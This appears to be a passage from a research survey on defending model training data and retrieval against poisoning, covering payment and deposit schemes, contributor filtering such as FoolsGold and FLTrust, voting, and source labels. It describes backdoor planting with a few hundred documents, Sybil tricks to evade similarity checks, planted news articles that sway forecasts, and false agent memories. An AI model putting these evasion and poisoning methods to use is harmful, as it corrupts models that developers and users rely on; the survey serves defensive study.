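Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, extend the idea from single answers to datasets. Their method pays each supplier according to the mutual information between its data and everyone else's, which measures how much one helps predict the other. This requires no trusted reference set. A buyer who had one could pay for data that improves results on it, but they point out that suppliers might then bias their data towards that set.

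Let θ be what the buyer wants to find out. The supplier's score is

score = log Σ [p(θ | supplier's data) × p(θ | others' data) / p(θ)]

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ. Suppose the question is whether a drug works, and the chance is 50% before anyone has seen data. The supplier's data raises it to 80%. The other suppliers' data will point to the correct answer with a probability of 90%, so this supplier expects it to favour the drug with a probability of 74%. The supplier's average score is 0.12 for honest data. Doctored data that raises the chance to 99% would score better whenever the others agreed but so much worse when they didn't that the average falls to 0.03. Data that points the other way, to a 20% chance, averages −0.38.

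Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is always an equilibrium under this scheme, though only a weak one, meaning that some lies may pay equally well. Under further conditions, any lie that would change the buyer's conclusion about θ earns strictly less. Even then, if θ is the drug's overall effect, a supplier can poison the data without losing any payment by adding false records that plant a trigger but leave the overall effect unchanged. For one common task, estimating an average when the spread of the data is known, the guarantee is weaker still, covering copied and withheld data but not necessarily other changes.

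The buyer also needs a statistical model of how the data arises, and different suppliers' data must be related only through θ. These conditions are reasonable for a drug trial but hard to meet for a language model's training text. Chen and colleagues also assume that the buyer can verify identities and that each supplier submits one dataset. They describe their results as mainly theoretical.

Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the scheme can pay people for meaningless data. Few people would take part if they might end up owing money, so the scheme rescales the scores to keep every payment at zero or above. If scores run from −2 to 1 and the most a supplier can earn is $900, someone who submits meaningless data with a score of 0 still collects $600, and a person with several fake accounts can do this several times. Chen and colleagues see a trade-off between attracting ordinary suppliers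 and keeping out malicious ones, and they leave it open.

Recent work uses language models to extend these ideas to written answers, where a buyer cannot just count matches because two people rarely write the same sentence. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to estimate how much information one written judgement gives about another. They found these estimates harder to manipulate by rephrasing or padding the text than grades from GPT-4o.

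*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines annotators who exaggerate their preferences to steer the finished model. It shows that with existing training methods, one such annotator can push the model well away from what the group wants. A method that removes every incentive to exaggerate can produce results k times worse than the best possible, where k is the number of annotators. The paper proposes a compromise based on the median, which limits one annotator's influence for the same reason that it limits a dishonest node's influence in an oracle committee. This method does not protect against an attacker who controls most of the annotators.

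### What a buyer should pay

Bad data can also drive good data out of the market. George Akerlof described this mechanism in 1970 using second-hand cars, where the seller knows which ones are "lemons" and the buyer does not. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, cites his work to explain why markets can fail without reputation.

Suppose a sound dataset is worth $100 to MediModels and costs $60 to produce, while a fabricated one is worthless and costs $10. If half the datasets on sale are sound and MediModels can't tell which, it should offer at most $50. Honest suppliers can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and only fabricated data remains. The market survives only if at least 60% of the datasets are sound. If the fabricated datasets are also poisoned and each would do $400 of damage, the required share rises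 to 92%.

A certificate can sustain such a market if it is harder for dishonest suppliers to obtain than for honest ones. Proof that records came from a licensed hospital may meet this condition, but proof that text came from a site where anyone can post does not, because a fabricator can get the same certificate. The buyer then goes back to paying a price based on average quality.

A buyer who inspects a dataset before paying for it may no longer need to buy it. A TEE could avoid this problem by testing the data and releasing only the results. The buyer must then decide what the results are worth. One popular answer is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that Ghorbani and Zou applied to training data in 2019. A supplier's Shapley value is how much the model improves when that supplier's data is added, averaged over every possible order in which the suppliers could join.

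Suppose hospital A's data and hospital B's data would each improve a model's accuracy by 6 points alone, and by 10 together. The first to join adds 6 and the second adds 4, so each hospital's value, averaged over the two orders, is 5. If A submits a second copy of its data under another name, B adds 6 only when it comes before both copies, which happens in a third of the orders, and otherwise adds 4. B's value drops to 4.67, and A's two accounts share the remaining 5.33, although the model is no better than before. As A adds more copies, its total approaches 6 and B's approaches 4.

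If MediModels paid less for data that closely resembles other submissions, honest hospitals with similar patients would lose money too, and peer prediction relies on similarity between honest reports. Chen and colleagues point out that the early work on paying by Shapley value did not formally examine whether suppliers would gain by lying.

The calculation also takes a lot of computing. With 20 suppliers there are over a million possible combinations, and each would need its own trained model, so buyers have to estimate the values from a sample of combinations. A supplier who hides 250 poisoned documents among thousands of useful ones would still earn a good price, because the poison hardly affects accuracy on ordinary test cases.

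### How large a deposit has to be

Payment schemes mostly reward good data. A stake adds a penalty for cheating, because the supplier loses it if caught. Suppose cheating brings a gain of G, the buyer detects it with probability p, and the stake is S. Cheating then earns the supplier G − pS on average, so the stake must be larger than G/p to deter it. With a gain of $50,000 and a 10% chance of detection, the stake must be more than $500,000.

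A good reputation works like an additional stake, since a supplier who loses it earns less in future. Tang cites a field experiment on eBay in which an established seller earned 8.1% more than the same seller did under new names. If data suppliers had a similar advantage, a company with sales of $100,000 a year would have $8,100 a year to lose. With a 10% chance of detection, it would have to stand to lose about 62 years of that income for the expected loss to outweigh a $50,000 gain from an attack. Reputation alone is therefore a weak deterrent against a valuable attack.

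MediModels also has to decide what each stake covers. If it asks for a fixed sum per account, an attacker can spread poisoned documents across many accounts and lose only the stakes on the accounts that MediModels catches. To guard against 250 poisoned documents from any combination of accounts, MediModels would need a stake of $500,000 for every 250 documents, or $2,000 per document. BigHospital would then have to deposit $2 billion for its million records. A fixed stake per supplier is affordable only if MediModels can stop people from opening several accounts.

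Stakes cost honest suppliers money too. If MediModels wrongly accuses 1% of honest batches, a supplier with a $500,000 stake loses an average of $5,000 per batch, which the price has to cover. Somebody also has to judge the accusations. Friedman and Resnick noted that, unlike an entry fee, a forfeitable bond needs a central authority. A smart contract can seize a deposit automatically, but it can't tell whether a dataset is poisoned. If MediModels were the judge and kept the money, it would have a reason to make false accusations.

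Stakes work best when the buyer controls what a cheat can gain. A lazy labeller who invents answers gains no more than the wages for the work, so a modest deposit may be enough. But a poisoner's gain usually comes from outside the transaction. A rival company might want MediModels' product to fail, or a criminal might want a coding assistant to install malware. The buyer does not know how much the attack is worth to them. If it is worth $50 million, the stake would have to exceed $500 million, and a government might be willing to lose that much.

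Late detection makes the problem worse, because the supplier may have taken its deposit back by the time someone uses a backdoor's trigger. If MediModels holds the deposit for a year and has only a 2% chance of finding the backdoor in that time, the required stake for the $50,000 attack rises to $2.5 million. Holding deposits for longer improves the chance of detection but also ties up honest suppliers' money. At 5% interest, a $500,000 deposit costs its owner $25,000 a year.

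After finding a backdoor, MediModels must identify who planted it before it can seize anyone's deposit. Signed provenance records would help because they tie each document to a supplier who cannot easily deny having sent it. If these records raised the chance of catching the culprit from 10% to 50%, the deposit needed to deter the $50,000 attack would fall from $500,000 to $100,000.

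## Experiments that filter or weight data by contributor

A record of who supplied each document can help a developer find the culprit after an attack, and could also help prevent one. If MediModels knows which hospital sent each record, it can measure how each hospital's data affects the model, then drop or give less weight to data that does harm. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, mostly on small image classifiers.

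### Training with and without each source

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, introduced what they believed was the first defence to filter poisoned data by its provenance. They reasoned that an attacker can usually take over only some of the sources, so poisoned examples will cluster by sensor, user account or software version. The developer groups the untrusted data by one such feature and checks each group in turn:

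1. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except this group.
2. Test both models on a trusted reference set.
3. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, discard the group for good.

An older method, RONI ("reject on negative impact"), makes a similar comparison for individual examples. One bad example rarely changes a model's accuracy noticeably, but a hundred from the same source may. Grouping examples by source also saves computation, because 1,000 examples from ten sources need about ten comparisons instead of 1,000.

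A second version works without a trusted reference set. The developer randomly splits each source's data, using half for training and half for testing. To judge a source, the developer removes its data from both halves, so that the source's own data doesn't affect the test. Baracaldo and colleagues illustrated this with 200 genuine points and 30 poisoned ones. Removing the poisoned points from the training half moved the model's dividing line from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the true value of 0. But accuracy on the test half fell from 82% to 78%, because the poisoned test points fitted the wrong line better. Removing those points too raised accuracy to 93%. Only a provenance record can show which points in the two halves came from the same source. This simulation is the only evidence for the second version, and two colluding sources could still protect each other's data.

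Baracaldo and colleagues tested the first version more fully, using simulated sensors that each sent only genuine data or only poisoned data. The table gives the accuracy of the finished model when each sensor contributed 50 examples. There were two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Sensors compromised | No defence | Improved RONI | Filtering by source | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
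| 10% | 86% | 89% | 83% | 93% |
| 20% | 62% | 66% | 73% | 93% |
| 30% | 50% | 51% | 73% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 92% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 56% | 91% |

Filtering by source did best in four of these five rows, but it did worse than no defence when 10% of sensors were compromised. Mistakenly discarding a whole source does more harm than discarding one example, because it removes 50 good examples at once. The results for heavy attacks are also erratic. In a run with 100 examples per sensor, neither method helped once half the sensors were compromised.

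The defence also needs a fairly large trusted reference set. Against this attack, it needed at least 120 verified examples to do better than no defence and about 280 to remove nearly all the poison. Against another attack, on images of handwritten 0s and 4s, 150 were enough. But the training set in that experiment had only 120 examples, so a developer with 150 verified examples could have trained on those instead.

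Both attacks were designed to lower overall accuracy, which is what the method measures. A backdoor can leave accuracy almost unchanged, so the test would miss it unless the reference set happened to contain the trigger. Even then, an attacker could send 250 poisoned documents from each of two accounts. With either account removed, the other's documents would still be enough for the simple backdoor in the pretraining experiments, so the test would flag neither. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest a variant that would avoid this second problem, in which the developer starts with trusted data and adds one source at a time, but they did not test it.

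### FoolsGold: discounting contributors who are too alike

In federated learning, the developer sees participants' updates to the model but not their data, so it can't remove one participant's data and retrain. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) shows how easily an attacker can exploit this. Ten honest participants each held images of a single handwritten digit, and the attacker added participants that trained on 1s labelled as 7s. With one such participant, the model misclassified 36% of 1s as 7s. With two, it misclassified 96%, because they outnumbered the only honest participant with any 1s. Accuracy on the other digits fell by less than two percentage points.

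Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that Sybils with a common goal will send updates that point in similar directions. It measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It adds up all the updates that each participant has sent so far, since those from a single round are noisy.
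2. It calculates the similarity between every two totals and notes each participant's highest figure.
3. It reduces the penalty for honest participants who happen to resemble a Sybil. If A's highest figure is lower than B's, it multiplies the similarity between A and B by the ratio of the two when judging A.
4. It gives each participant a weight of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and pushes them towards 0 or 1.
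5. It multiplies each new update by its sender's weight and adds the results to the model.

Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95, and an honest clinic has a similarity of 0.38 to one of them. Step 3 reduces the clinic's similarity to 0.38 × 0.38/0.95, or 0.15. The clinic's initial weight is then 0.85, and each Sybil's is 0.05. Step 4 raises the clinic's weight to 1 and lowers each Sybil's to 0.

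FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 Sybils on a system with ten honest participants. It works better against larger groups, because they give it more evidence. It works worst against a lone attacker, who has no other attacker to resemble. To handle that case, Fung and colleagues combined it with Multi-Krum, a method that discards updates far from the rest. The combination stopped a lone attacker and five Sybils at the same time, which neither method could do by itself.

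Fung and colleagues also attacked their own defence, FoolsGold. If two Sybils both want to send a poisoned update *a*, one can send *a* + *z* and the other *a* − *z*, where *z* is random noise. The two updates look different but still add up to 2*a*. The attack worked when FoolsGold compared all the parameters, but failed when it compared only the tenth or less that mattered most to the model's answers, because noise in those parameters would also spoil the attack. Comparing only about 1% made the model less accurate, because honest participants began to look like Sybils.

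In a more patient attack, the Sybils track how similar they look and send poison only while that similarity is low. FoolsGold makes this harder. At a very cautious setting, the attacker needed at least ten Sybils for each honest participant with opposing data, whereas without FoolsGold it only had to outnumber them. But Fung and colleagues accept that a well-informed attacker with enough Sybils can win. They suggest comparing random subsets of the updates so that attackers can't predict how similar they will look, though they did not test this. FoolsGold is therefore most useful when new accounts are hard to get.

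FoolsGold compares every pair of participants, which takes 499,500 calculations a round for 1,000 participants. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) criticises this limit and proposes a successor, SybilWall, for networks that have no central server. FoolsGold must also see each participant's update separately, so it can't be combined with privacy methods that show the server only the total. It penalises similar updates, so it is also hard to combine with peer prediction, which pays people because their honest reports resemble one another.

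### FLTrust: comparing contributors with trusted data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, argue that defences without any trusted data are weak because, from the server's point of view, every participant could be malicious. In their method, the developer's own staff collect and label a small trusted reference set, typically 100 examples. In each round, the server trains on this set to produce an update of its own. It then treats each participant's update as follows:

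1. It calculates the cosine similarity between the participant's update and its own.
2. If the result is negative, it replaces it with zero. This gives the participant's trust score.
3. It scales the update to the same length as its own, so nobody gains influence by sending a huge one.
4. It averages the scaled updates, weighted by trust score.

Suppose a clinic's update has a similarity of 0.8 to the server's update, while an attacker's is a thousand times longer and has a similarity of 0.2. After scaling, the attacker's update counts a quarter as much as the clinic's. If it had pointed away from the server's update, it would not have counted at all.

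Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, usually with 20% of participants malicious. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a model trained with ordinary averaging misclassified 16% of images without an attack and up to 90% with one. With FLTrust, the figures were 18% and at most 20%. One backdoor worked every time against ordinary averaging, 2% of the time against FLTrust, and 96% of the time against taking the median of each parameter, the technique that protects oracle committees. The median is less useful here because honest participants' updates differ from one another far more than honest price reports do.

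Cao and colleagues then designed an attack for FLTrust in which the attacker knew everything about the system, including every participant's updates. With 20% of participants malicious, the error rate on each dataset was at most four percentage points higher than that of ordinary averaging without an attack. FLTrust remained effective with 40% to 60% of participants malicious, depending on the dataset. But this attack was designed only to raise the general error rate. The backdoor attack they tested was a standard one, not adapted to FLTrust, so its low success rate is weaker evidence. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

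They also prove a limit on how far any number of malicious participants can move the model. The proof assumes that the training problem has a single best solution and no other local minima, and that everyone's data comes from the same distribution. Neural networks do not meet the first condition, and data from hospitals with different patients does not meet the second.

A prop would prevent doctored updates by training the model inside a TEE, but an attacker may be able to do much the same damage with poisoned data. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) chose a harmful update and then searched for images that would produce something close to it. With as little as 1% of the training data poisoned, an image classifier did no better than guessing. This was a worst case, because the attacker could see the model's parameters at every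 step and prepare new images each time. A TEE that hid the unfinished model and accepted the data only once would take away both advantages.

### Giving each source one vote

FoolsGold and FLTrust estimate which contributors are dishonest, and those estimates can be wrong. A voting method doesn't need them. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and uses the answer that most of the models give.

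Suppose each of 25 hospitals supplies the data for one model. For a particular scan, 18 models predict "tumour" and 7 predict "no tumour". A corrupt hospital can affect only its own model, so it can switch at most one vote. Five corrupt hospitals could reduce the result to 13 to 12, leaving "tumour" as the majority answer, but a sixth could change it. In general, an answer that leads by L votes is safe against up to (L − 1)/2 corrupt sources, rounded down.

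This guarantee holds for any kind of poisoned data, including backdoors, so an attacker gains nothing by studying the defence. It applies to each answer separately and means only that corrupt sources have not changed that answer. The vote can still be wrong if the honest hospitals' data is wrong.

Provenance makes a large difference here. If the developer divided documents at random, each part would receive about ten of 250 poisoned documents from one source, and the guarantee would be worthless because every model might be corrupt. Keeping each source's documents together confines all 250 to one model, which has one vote. The attacker would then need six accounts in different parts to overturn an 18-to-7 result, so the method still depends on limiting Sybils.

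Splitting the data among models lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of it. In an extreme example from Cao and colleagues, a digit classifier trained only on the server's 100 examples misclassified 21% of images, compared with 5% for the full FLTrust system. Voting makes up for some of this loss, but a guarantee against five corrupt sources requires at least 18 of 25 votes. The table shows how often the correct answer would get that many votes if the models made mistakes independently.

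| Accuracy of each model | Correct answer wins the vote | Correct answer wins with at least 18 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost always | 99.8% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 89% |
| 70% | 98% | 51% |

If each model is right 70% of the time, the vote is nearly always right but is guaranteed to withstand five corrupt sources only half the time. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult cases, so the actual figures would differ. Each answer also requires running 25 models instead of one, which would be expensive with large language models.

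Voting suits problems where every source sees the same kinds of cases. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, only one of the 25 models will have learned to recognise it, and the other 24 will outvote that model.

### Cleaning data from a few verified examples

Two defences from 2026 judge individual examples instead of contributors. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) starts with 22 verified images, of which 20 are clean (two from each of ten categories) and two are known to be poisoned. Existing methods often require hundreds or thousands of clean examples and don't use poisoned ones.

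SAGE uses a neural network, trained on a separate set of images, to measure how similar two images are. It compares each remaining training image with all 22 examples, 20 clean and two poisoned, and gives more weight to the examples that resemble it most. It discards the image if the poisoned examples receive at least half of the total weight. For that to happen, the average poisoned example must get at least ten times as much weight as the average clean one.

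Han and colleagues tested SAGE on clean-label attacks that change the images only slightly. They cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of such images. Against three attacks that each aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen image, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000. It discarded between 1.5% and 2% of the training set. The attacks' success rates, which ranged from 15% to 100% without SAGE, fell to 5% or less. One rival method did about as well against one of these attacks but discarded about 20,000 images.

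SAGE was less effective against backdoors. One attack's success rate fell from 91% to 13%, but another's fell only from 94% to 46%. On a harder image dataset with 200 categories, SAGE found about half of the poison and reduced one attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

Requiring two confirmed examples is a serious restriction, because the developer must already have found part of the attack. Han and colleagues did not test attackers who make their poisoned images unlike one another, though they recognise that this threatens the method's central assumption. They also warn that the method may work less well on medical images. The approach in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) needs many more known examples. Gupta and Passerone train their detectors of poisoned images on 10% to 50% of their data, and report that the best design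 also worked on image collections not used in its training.

Source labels could make SAGE more useful by showing which contributors have unusually many flagged records. In the 50,000-image tests, SAGE wrongly discarded about 0.5% to 1% of clean images. If that rate held for medical records, an honest clinic with 1,000 records would expect five to ten false alarms. A clinic of the same size with 250 flagged records would stand out, even though no single flag proves poisoning, and MediModels could inspect its data more closely. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE with source labels, and false alarm rates would probably vary more between honest clinics than this calculation assumes.

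### Honest contributors with unusual data

Methods that compare contributors with a norm can mistake unusual data for malicious data. Fung and colleagues found this when they applied RONI to federated learning. They gave the server 10,000 verified images with all ten digits equally represented, and ran an attack with five Sybils. RONI gave negative scores to all five Sybils and to nine of the ten honest participants. Each honest participant had only one digit, so its updates made the model worse at the others. The only honest participant with a positive score held 1s, the digit the Sybils were mislabelling, so its updates presumably helped to repair the damage.

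FLTrust depends on how well the trusted reference set represents all contributors' data. Cao and colleagues tested this on eight categories of tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer by increasing the share of the reference set that came from one category. The table gives the share of images the trained model misclassified.

| Share of reference set from one category | No attack | Attack designed for FLTrust |
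|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (the same as in the full data) | 10% | 13% |
| 40% | 11% | 14% |
| 60% | 13% | 89% |
| 80% | 13% | 89% |
| 100% | 89% | 89% |

With 60% or 80% from one category, the system works almost normally until somebody attacks it, so a developer who checked only its everyday accuracy would not notice that the protection was gone.

A specialist clinic might be the only supplier with records of a rare disease, so a method that drops the clinic would make the model worse for patients with that disease. Better reference data would help. SAGE wrongly discarded around 200 clean images when its verified examples covered every category evenly, and between 1,500 and 2,200 when Han and colleagues picked the examples at random. But MediModels can include a rare disease in its reference data only if it knows about the disease and has verified cases. Until then, it would be safer to inspect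 a low-scoring clinic's data than to exclude it automatically.

This is unlikely to be just a flaw in the current methods, because Bouaziz and colleagues cite a proof that no method can estimate the honest average beyond a certain precision when some participants are malicious. That precision falls as models grow and as honest participants' data varies more.

### When the source labels are wrong

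Most of these experiments also assume that the developer knows which source sent which data. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that nobody can forge the provenance records and that sources do not collude. They point out that a hacked account is still the true origin of whatever it sends, but a method that rates the account by its past would then be rating the account's owner instead of the attacker.

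The sensors in the experiment sent either all poison or none, whereas a hospital may send 250 poisoned records among a million good ones. Dropping all of the hospital's data would reduce accuracy, so the method would keep it. Grouping records by patient would make each group too small to affect accuracy measurably. Grouping them by the employee who entered them might isolate a dishonest clerk, provided the hospital logs who entered each record and the clerk can't use a colleague's password. The developer therefore needs more than a signature from the hospital as a whole, because the provenance records must be detailed enough to separate data by the route an attacker could use, such as one employee's account.

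FoolsGold needs each contributor to keep the same identifier over time. When Fung and colleagues turned off its memory of earlier rounds, five Sybils sending noisy updates succeeded in an attack that the full version had stopped. Attackers who changed accounts every round could have a similar effect, because a new account has no history.

Voting is even more sensitive to wrong source labels. If the records attribute some of one corrupt hospital's documents to five honest hospitals, that hospital can poison six models instead of one. It could then overturn an 18-to-7 vote, which should have been safe against five corrupt sources.

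## Experiments with source information in language models

In the defences described so far, developers use source labels to drop or discount contributors, but do not give the labels to the model. A developer could instead put each document's label before its text and let training determine how much each source counts. MediModels would then not have to choose between keeping and discarding a doubtful clinic's records. It could also label the documents that a trained model retrieves to answer questions.

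### Learning which source is reliable

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can learn a source's reliability from ordinary training. The researchers used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and facts about 4,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with random aliases. Some training examples were questions and answers, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Others were definitions, such as "xyz Cleopatra", preceded by one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the "reliable" tag always fitted the answers, and those with the "unreliable" tag never did.

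The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions or answers. They then asked the model about the new aliases and counted how many answers exactly matched a correct one. The model did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The tags had no meaning of their own, so the difference must have come from the earlier training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference "small but significant". Among the Pythia models they fine-tuned, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

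"Reliable" here means only that a source agrees with the rest of the training data. An attacker who supplied both false definitions and answers that match them would also look reliable. The researchers raise a similar worry about conspiracy theories, which can have a lot of support that seems consistent.

In one variation, about 95% of definitions with the reliable tag were true and about 95% of those with the unreliable tag were false. The model learned false definitions with the reliable tag better than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though its training data included answers that contradicted the false ones. If this carried over to real data, a model would learn 250 false records from BigHospital more readily because the hospital had also supplied a million good ones.

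When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind each alias, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. A developer would want an unknown source to rank between a good one and a bad one. The researchers could not explain this result, and it did not occur when they combined the two stages of training.

They suggest two mechanisms for the main effect:

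- **Gradient alignment.** Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. After the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag pushed them in a direction more like the one needed to answer questions about that alias. Measurements confirmed this difference. The effect also weakened when the model processed more examples per update, as the theory predicts, but so did the model's performance in general.
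- **Selective retrieval.** The model may store definitions from the two sources differently and learn to draw on the reliable ones. The researchers tried to read the tag from the model's internal activity while it answered questions. They failed with the standard word order, so the model probably does not look up the tag when it answers.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers another account, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because this would explain the rest of its training data. It treats the experiment as an example of a more general ability to reason from facts seen in training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they have no conclusive explanation and have studied only toy datasets.

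### Training on text with its web address

Web pages have addresses but no reliability labels. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They omitted it for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. A standard model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

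The model benefited from source labels even without information about a site's reputation. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average was still 56.7%. With short topic descriptions written by another model, it was 56.6%. The labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together. The model may also learn which groups are most useful, as it did with the random tags, but Gao and colleagues leave this question open.

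Adding a web address to the prompt could also change the model's answers. On a common-sense test, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address before each question, and 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan. Invented addresses worked too, so an address in a prompt affects the kind of text the model produces but isn't evidence of where that text came from.

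Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a more limited benefit with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training on 60 billion tokens with full web addresses matched standard training on 100 billion, but only in tests that included five worked examples. Without examples, the final scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. They also could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method, possibly because they used different data and tests. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that labels in training can make a model worse at interpreting short prompts.

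Fan and colleagues also tried labelling each page with a quality score from 0 to 5, which is closer to a reputation score. These labels gave no clear benefit, and adding them to the address lowered the five-example average from 47.8% to 46.1%.

None of these experiments planted false documents in the training data. A useful next step would be to repeat the 250-document poisoning experiment with and without source labels.

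### Planted documents at run time

Attacks at run time can succeed with only a few documents. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) cites an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, that succeeded about 90% of the time with five planted texts per question.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested news-based forecasting systems built on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each of 500 questions with known outcomes, the system searched 17.4 million articles and estimated a probability. The attacker could only publish articles, which a language model wrote to support the desired answer. In the main test, 56% of the forecasts that started below 50% rose above 50% after one such article, 74% after five and 89% after ten. After five false articles about the cryptocurrency company Tether, the system's estimate of the company's chance of insolvency rose from 15% to 95%.

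Even five balanced articles pushed 30% of forecasts past the threshold, so the false content accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points. The forecasters were also weak to begin with, as all of them were less accurate than a constant forecast of 15%, the share of events that happened. Stronger models might resist false content better.

Selecting articles more strictly did not help. The planted articles scored an average of 5.8 out of 6 for relevance, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones, because the attacker had written them for the question. A system that kept fewer articles was slightly easier to manipulate, since planted ones made up a larger share of those that remained.

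The articles raised the forecast by about 21 percentage points whether they were labelled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website.

Models can respond to explicit reliability labels. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes a test that swapped "high" and "low" reliability labels and left the evidence unchanged. The models' confidence and their decisions to search further changed as intended in 49 of 50 comparisons. But an attacker who can change the labels can exploit this response.

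Models also give weight to information they should disregard. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions along with another predictor's answer and stated accuracy. Both models moved substantially towards the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than guessing, or 0%, which meant the answer was certainly wrong. They also moved further at 1% than at 5%.

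Instructions do not reliably fix this. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise a topic from two texts, one from Reuters and one of unknown origin, and to ignore the unreliable source. The unreliable source still influenced 43% of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 29% by GPT-4o and 24% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) reports that in product recommendations, telling models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands backfired on closed-source models. The harm was greatest for smartphones, at 32 percentage points.

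### Enforcing source rules outside the model

Lu and Zhang conclude that source-based defences have to work outside the model. They tested one such defence and two that do not use source information. The table shows how often an attack pushed a forecast above 50%. Without an attack, random variation did this about 12% of the time.

| Defence | Attack | Forecasts pushed above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | One article | 56% |
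| None | Five articles | 74% |
| Accept only approved publishers | Five articles from obscure publishers | 14% |
| Accept only approved publishers | Five articles with a false publisher name | 77% |
| Make a separate forecast from each article and take the median | One article | 18% |
| Make a separate forecast from each article and take the median | Five articles | 52% |
| Remove unusually predictable text | Five ordinary machine-written articles | None: the filter removed every article |
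| Remove unusually predictable text | Five articles written with more varied wording | 67% |

The approved list worked until the attacker lied about the publisher. Signed articles would prevent such lies, as would an oracle that proves which website an article came from. But Lu and Zhang's list contained the 2,000 publishers with the most articles in the collection, so a content farm that published enough could get on the list and pass an identity check without lying.

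Taking the median works for the same reason as in an oracle committee, as long as planted articles are in the minority. When five of about seven forecasts came from planted articles, those five controlled the result. Allowing only one forecast per verified publisher would stop a single publisher from doing this, but not an attacker who registers five websites. Lu and Zhang recommend checking whether sources with independent origins agree, but they did not test this.

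A system can also rank documents by source instead of excluding some of them. Karunanidhi tested this on Aegis, a memory store for AI agents made by Karunanidhi's company. The agent answered questions about past conversations, and the attacker added three false exchanges per question, such as one giving the wrong number of Spotify playlists. These made up 1.2% of the memory and cut accuracy from 85% to 30%. Aegis's screening of new memories for malicious content caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but it blocked none of the 360 false memories. They were ordinary sentences, and detecting that they were wrong would have required already having the correct answers.

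Leaving out some smaller terms, Aegis ranked memories by this formula:

score = 0.60 × similarity to the question + 0.15 × trust

Trust was 0.7 for memories from the user's own conversations and 0 for those from untrusted channels, such as web pages. The ranking gave trust a weight of 0.15, so a genuine memory had a lead of 0.15 × 0.7, or 0.105. Similarity to the question had a weight of 0.60, so a false memory could overcome this lead by being 0.105/0.60, or 0.175, more similar. The attacker's memories reused the question's wording and gained 0.32, so the ranking hardly helped, and accuracy was 32%.

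Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, which raised an attacker's required similarity advantage to 0.54. The table shows accuracy when the ranking excludes trust and when it uses the new weights.

| What came through untrusted channels | Trust ignored | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false memories | 30% | 48% |
| The false memories and a fifth of the genuine ones, none of which held an answer | 32% | 70% |
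| The genuine memories that held the answers, with no attack | 86% | 4% |

The 70% figure is too favourable, because the new weights also removed irrelevant material that could distract the model. In the last row, relying on the channel meant that the system never retrieved the memories it needed, although almost all of its failures were refusals to answer rather than false statements.

Karunanidhi proposes limiting the share of retrieved text that can come from untrusted channels, but has not built this. The limit would have to be tight, because accuracy in the undefended test fell to 30% when false memories made up only 20% of the retrieved text.

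### Where source ratings come from

Someone has to assign the ratings and keep them up to date. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) criticises a design for not specifying how to determine whether a source was reliable. If the system based ratings on its own filter's decisions, one false alarm would lower an honest source's rating and make further false alarms more likely. New sources would have little history, and a hacked source could keep its good rating until enough bad documents were discovered.

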